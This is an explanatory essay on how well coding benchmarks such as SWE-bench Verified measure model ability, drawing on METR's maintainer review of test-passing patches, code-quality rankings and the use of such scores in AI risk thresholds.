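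Even a large lead may not carry over to another benchmark. GPT-5.5 was more than 21 points behind Fable 5 on Pro, but *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) puts it about 10 points ahead on behavioural tests. The two benchmarks differ in their tasks, instructions and grading, so the reversal can't be attributed to faulty tasks alone. But it does show that a single leaderboard is weak evidence of which model is better at coding in general.

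### What maintainers would merge

Developers judge each other's work by more than tests. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026; PRs are pull requests), four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches that five AI models wrote for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The oldest model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

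The maintainers reviewed each patch in GitHub and either accepted it or requested changes. METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written it. They couldn't run the projects' usual automated checks, but they knew the patches had passed a set of tests. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models.

Maintainers don't always agree with each other or with their own past decisions. To measure this, METR had maintainers review 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68%, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model whose patches were accepted for 34% of tasks would therefore get an adjusted score of 50%.

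On average, the adjusted scores were 24.2 percentage points below the hidden-test scores, and the unadjusted scores were 34.9 points below. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and that the maintainers would have merged their patches on about 23%. The maintainers would therefore have merged around 39% of the passing patches, compared with 68% of the human patches. METR concludes that roughly half of the passing patches would not be merged, even allowing for inconsistent reviewers.

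The 68% baseline is uncertain because it comes from only 47 human patches. Some maintainers may also have recognised code that was already in their project, which would raise the baseline and make the models look worse by comparison. But METR got a similar result when it counted every patch that a maintainer rated at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met that easier standard, so the models' patches didn't fail only because they needed small final corrections.

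The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. The models may have been worse at pytest, or its reviewer may have been stricter, but one or two maintainers per project are too few to tell which. The models also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor can revise a patch after a maintainer's comments. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models couldn't write acceptable patches. Newer models may also do better.

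### Faults in the task and faults in the code

The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting patches that had passed the tests. Some patches didn't fix the reported problem or had bugs, some broke other code, and some were poorly written, for example because they were verbose or ignored the project's standards.

The first two reasons indicate a fault in the benchmark, because tests with better coverage would have rejected those patches. Poor code quality isn't necessarily the benchmark's fault, since a patch can be unpleasant to maintain even when the task is fair and its tests are correct. Adding missing requirements to the issue report wouldn't improve code quality much, because a project's style is usually visible in the surrounding code.

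The mix of reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more passing patches that didn't work properly. Claude Opus 4 had about the same share of acceptable patches as 3.7 Sonnet, but more of its rejected patches passed the tests and failed only on code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

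Ehrenberg's results for newer models on *Senior SWE-Bench* show how much this can affect a ranking. A "basic" solve passes the behavioural tests, while a "tasteful" one must also satisfy a judge of code quality and the design preferences in the task's rubric.

| Model | Basic solves | Tasteful solves |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.8% | 15.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 46.5% | 29.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.8% | 25.0% |
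| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.5% | 17.4% |

GPT-5.5 goes from first to last. Neither ranking is wrong, because they measure different things. Someone who needs a working script once can use the first column, while someone who will maintain the code for years should care more about the second.

METR also looked for the opposite error, valid patches that the hidden tests had rejected. The maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found this error in only one task (3.7%). This seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit, which found overly strict tests in 49 of the 138 tasks it examined.

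The conflict deserves little weight for several reasons. METR didn't choose the 31 patches at random, and with 27 tasks the true rate could be close to 20%. None of the 27 can be from Django, sympy or pylint, the sources of OpenAI's best-known examples. The maintainers also applied a higher standard. If a patch solves the user's problem but is badly written, and it fails only because of an unguessable name, OpenAI would count it as wrongly rejected by a strict test, but METR would count the rejection as correct.

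### Which claims a score can support

Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models. Of the papers describing these benchmarks, 53.4% presented evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to measure, and 31.2% compared it with a more realistic setting, as METR did for SWE-bench Verified. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so unsupported rankings are also common outside coding.

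One of their recommendations is to examine why models fail. The benchmark is probably valid if models fail because they lack the ability it is meant to measure, but it needs changing if they fail for some other reason. By this standard, a failed import of `get_annotation` is evidence against the benchmark's validity, and SWE-Llama's mistake with the Sphinx setting is evidence for it.

Another reason to fix faulty tasks is to measure only the intended ability. Guessing names, remembering release notes and finding fixes online are separate skills from programming, but a resolve rate counts them together with it.

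Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a generally valid measure of how well models solve such problems, but they ask for more care when people treat it as a measure of logical reasoning. A similar limit applies to SWE-bench Verified. A score of 97% is good evidence that a model can resolve most reported bugs with short fixes in 12 Python projects well enough to pass the projects' tests. Claims about unfamiliar projects need evidence from tasks the model can't have seen, and reviewers as well as tests need to judge whether code is mergeable.

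Coding scores are even weaker evidence of how well models do ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for an employee, not even the two at the top of its index of general capabilities. Those tasks differ from fixing bugs, so the result doesn't contradict high coding scores, but it is a reason not to base claims about replacing staff on those scores.

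### Decisions that depend on the score

In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) points out that companies use coding scores to promote models and to choose which tools to buy. A score that is too high usually harms a buyer more than one that is too low. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to publish an audit trail, including audit results, hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked solutions, and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks.

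The second score, on the clean subset, would be especially useful because it directly estimates the pass rate on fair tasks. A reader could also compare it with the full score to work out how often the model passes the unfair ones. A model that scores 80% on the full set and 85% on the clean subset would be a better choice than one that scores 82% on both, if the subset is large enough and similar in difficulty.

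In risk assessment, a score that is too low can be more dangerous than one that is too high. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified as part of its Preparedness Framework, which it uses to track whether its models could cause severe harm. The ability to complete software tasks without help was a key part of the framework's "Medium" risk level for model autonomy. A benchmark with many impossible tasks could make a model seem to be below that level when it wasn't.

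Code quality matters less when assessing risk. A model that works autonomously for hours may be dangerous even if no maintainer would accept its coding style, so METR's lower figures shouldn't reassure a risk assessor much.

Anthropic used the same benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, to measure progress toward a capability checkpoint. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 describes the checkpoint as the ability to autonomously perform a wide range of software tasks lasting two to eight hours. Anthropic aimed to have met, or be close to meeting, a stricter security standard called ASL-3 by the time a model reached it. The threshold was an average pass rate above 50% over ten trials on the 45 tasks that reviewers had estimated would take over an hour.

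Opus 4.5 solved 21 of the 45 hard tasks, or 46.7%, just below the threshold. A few faulty tasks could change that result. If four of the 45 were unfair and the model failed all four, it solved 21 of the 41 fair tasks, or 51%. If the hard tasks are faulty at the same rate as the whole benchmark in OpenAI's audit, about seven are unfair. Opus 4.5's pass rate on the other 38 would then be 55% if it failed all seven and 37% if it passed them all.

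Even if none of the 45 tasks were faulty, they would be weak evidence for the claim. Their time estimates start at one hour instead of two, and only three are over four hours. A model could pass half of them without being able to do half of a typical set of two-to-eight-hour tasks.

Anthropic didn't rely on this test alone. For its next threshold, the ability to replace an entry-level researcher, it also used internal research tasks and surveyed 18 of its staff, none of whom thought Opus 4.5 had crossed that threshold. But the *Claude Sonnet 4.6 system card* still listed the 45 tasks as an evaluation in February 2026, the month OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores.

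Since then, scores have moved well past the threshold. Opus 5 failed 15 of the 500 tasks on Vals AI's leaderboard. Even if all 15 were among the 45 hard tasks, it passed the other 30, or 67%. A score that high is no longer evidence that a model is below the checkpoint, but it isn't strong evidence that the model has reached it either, because the tasks are short and the model may have memorised some of the fixes.
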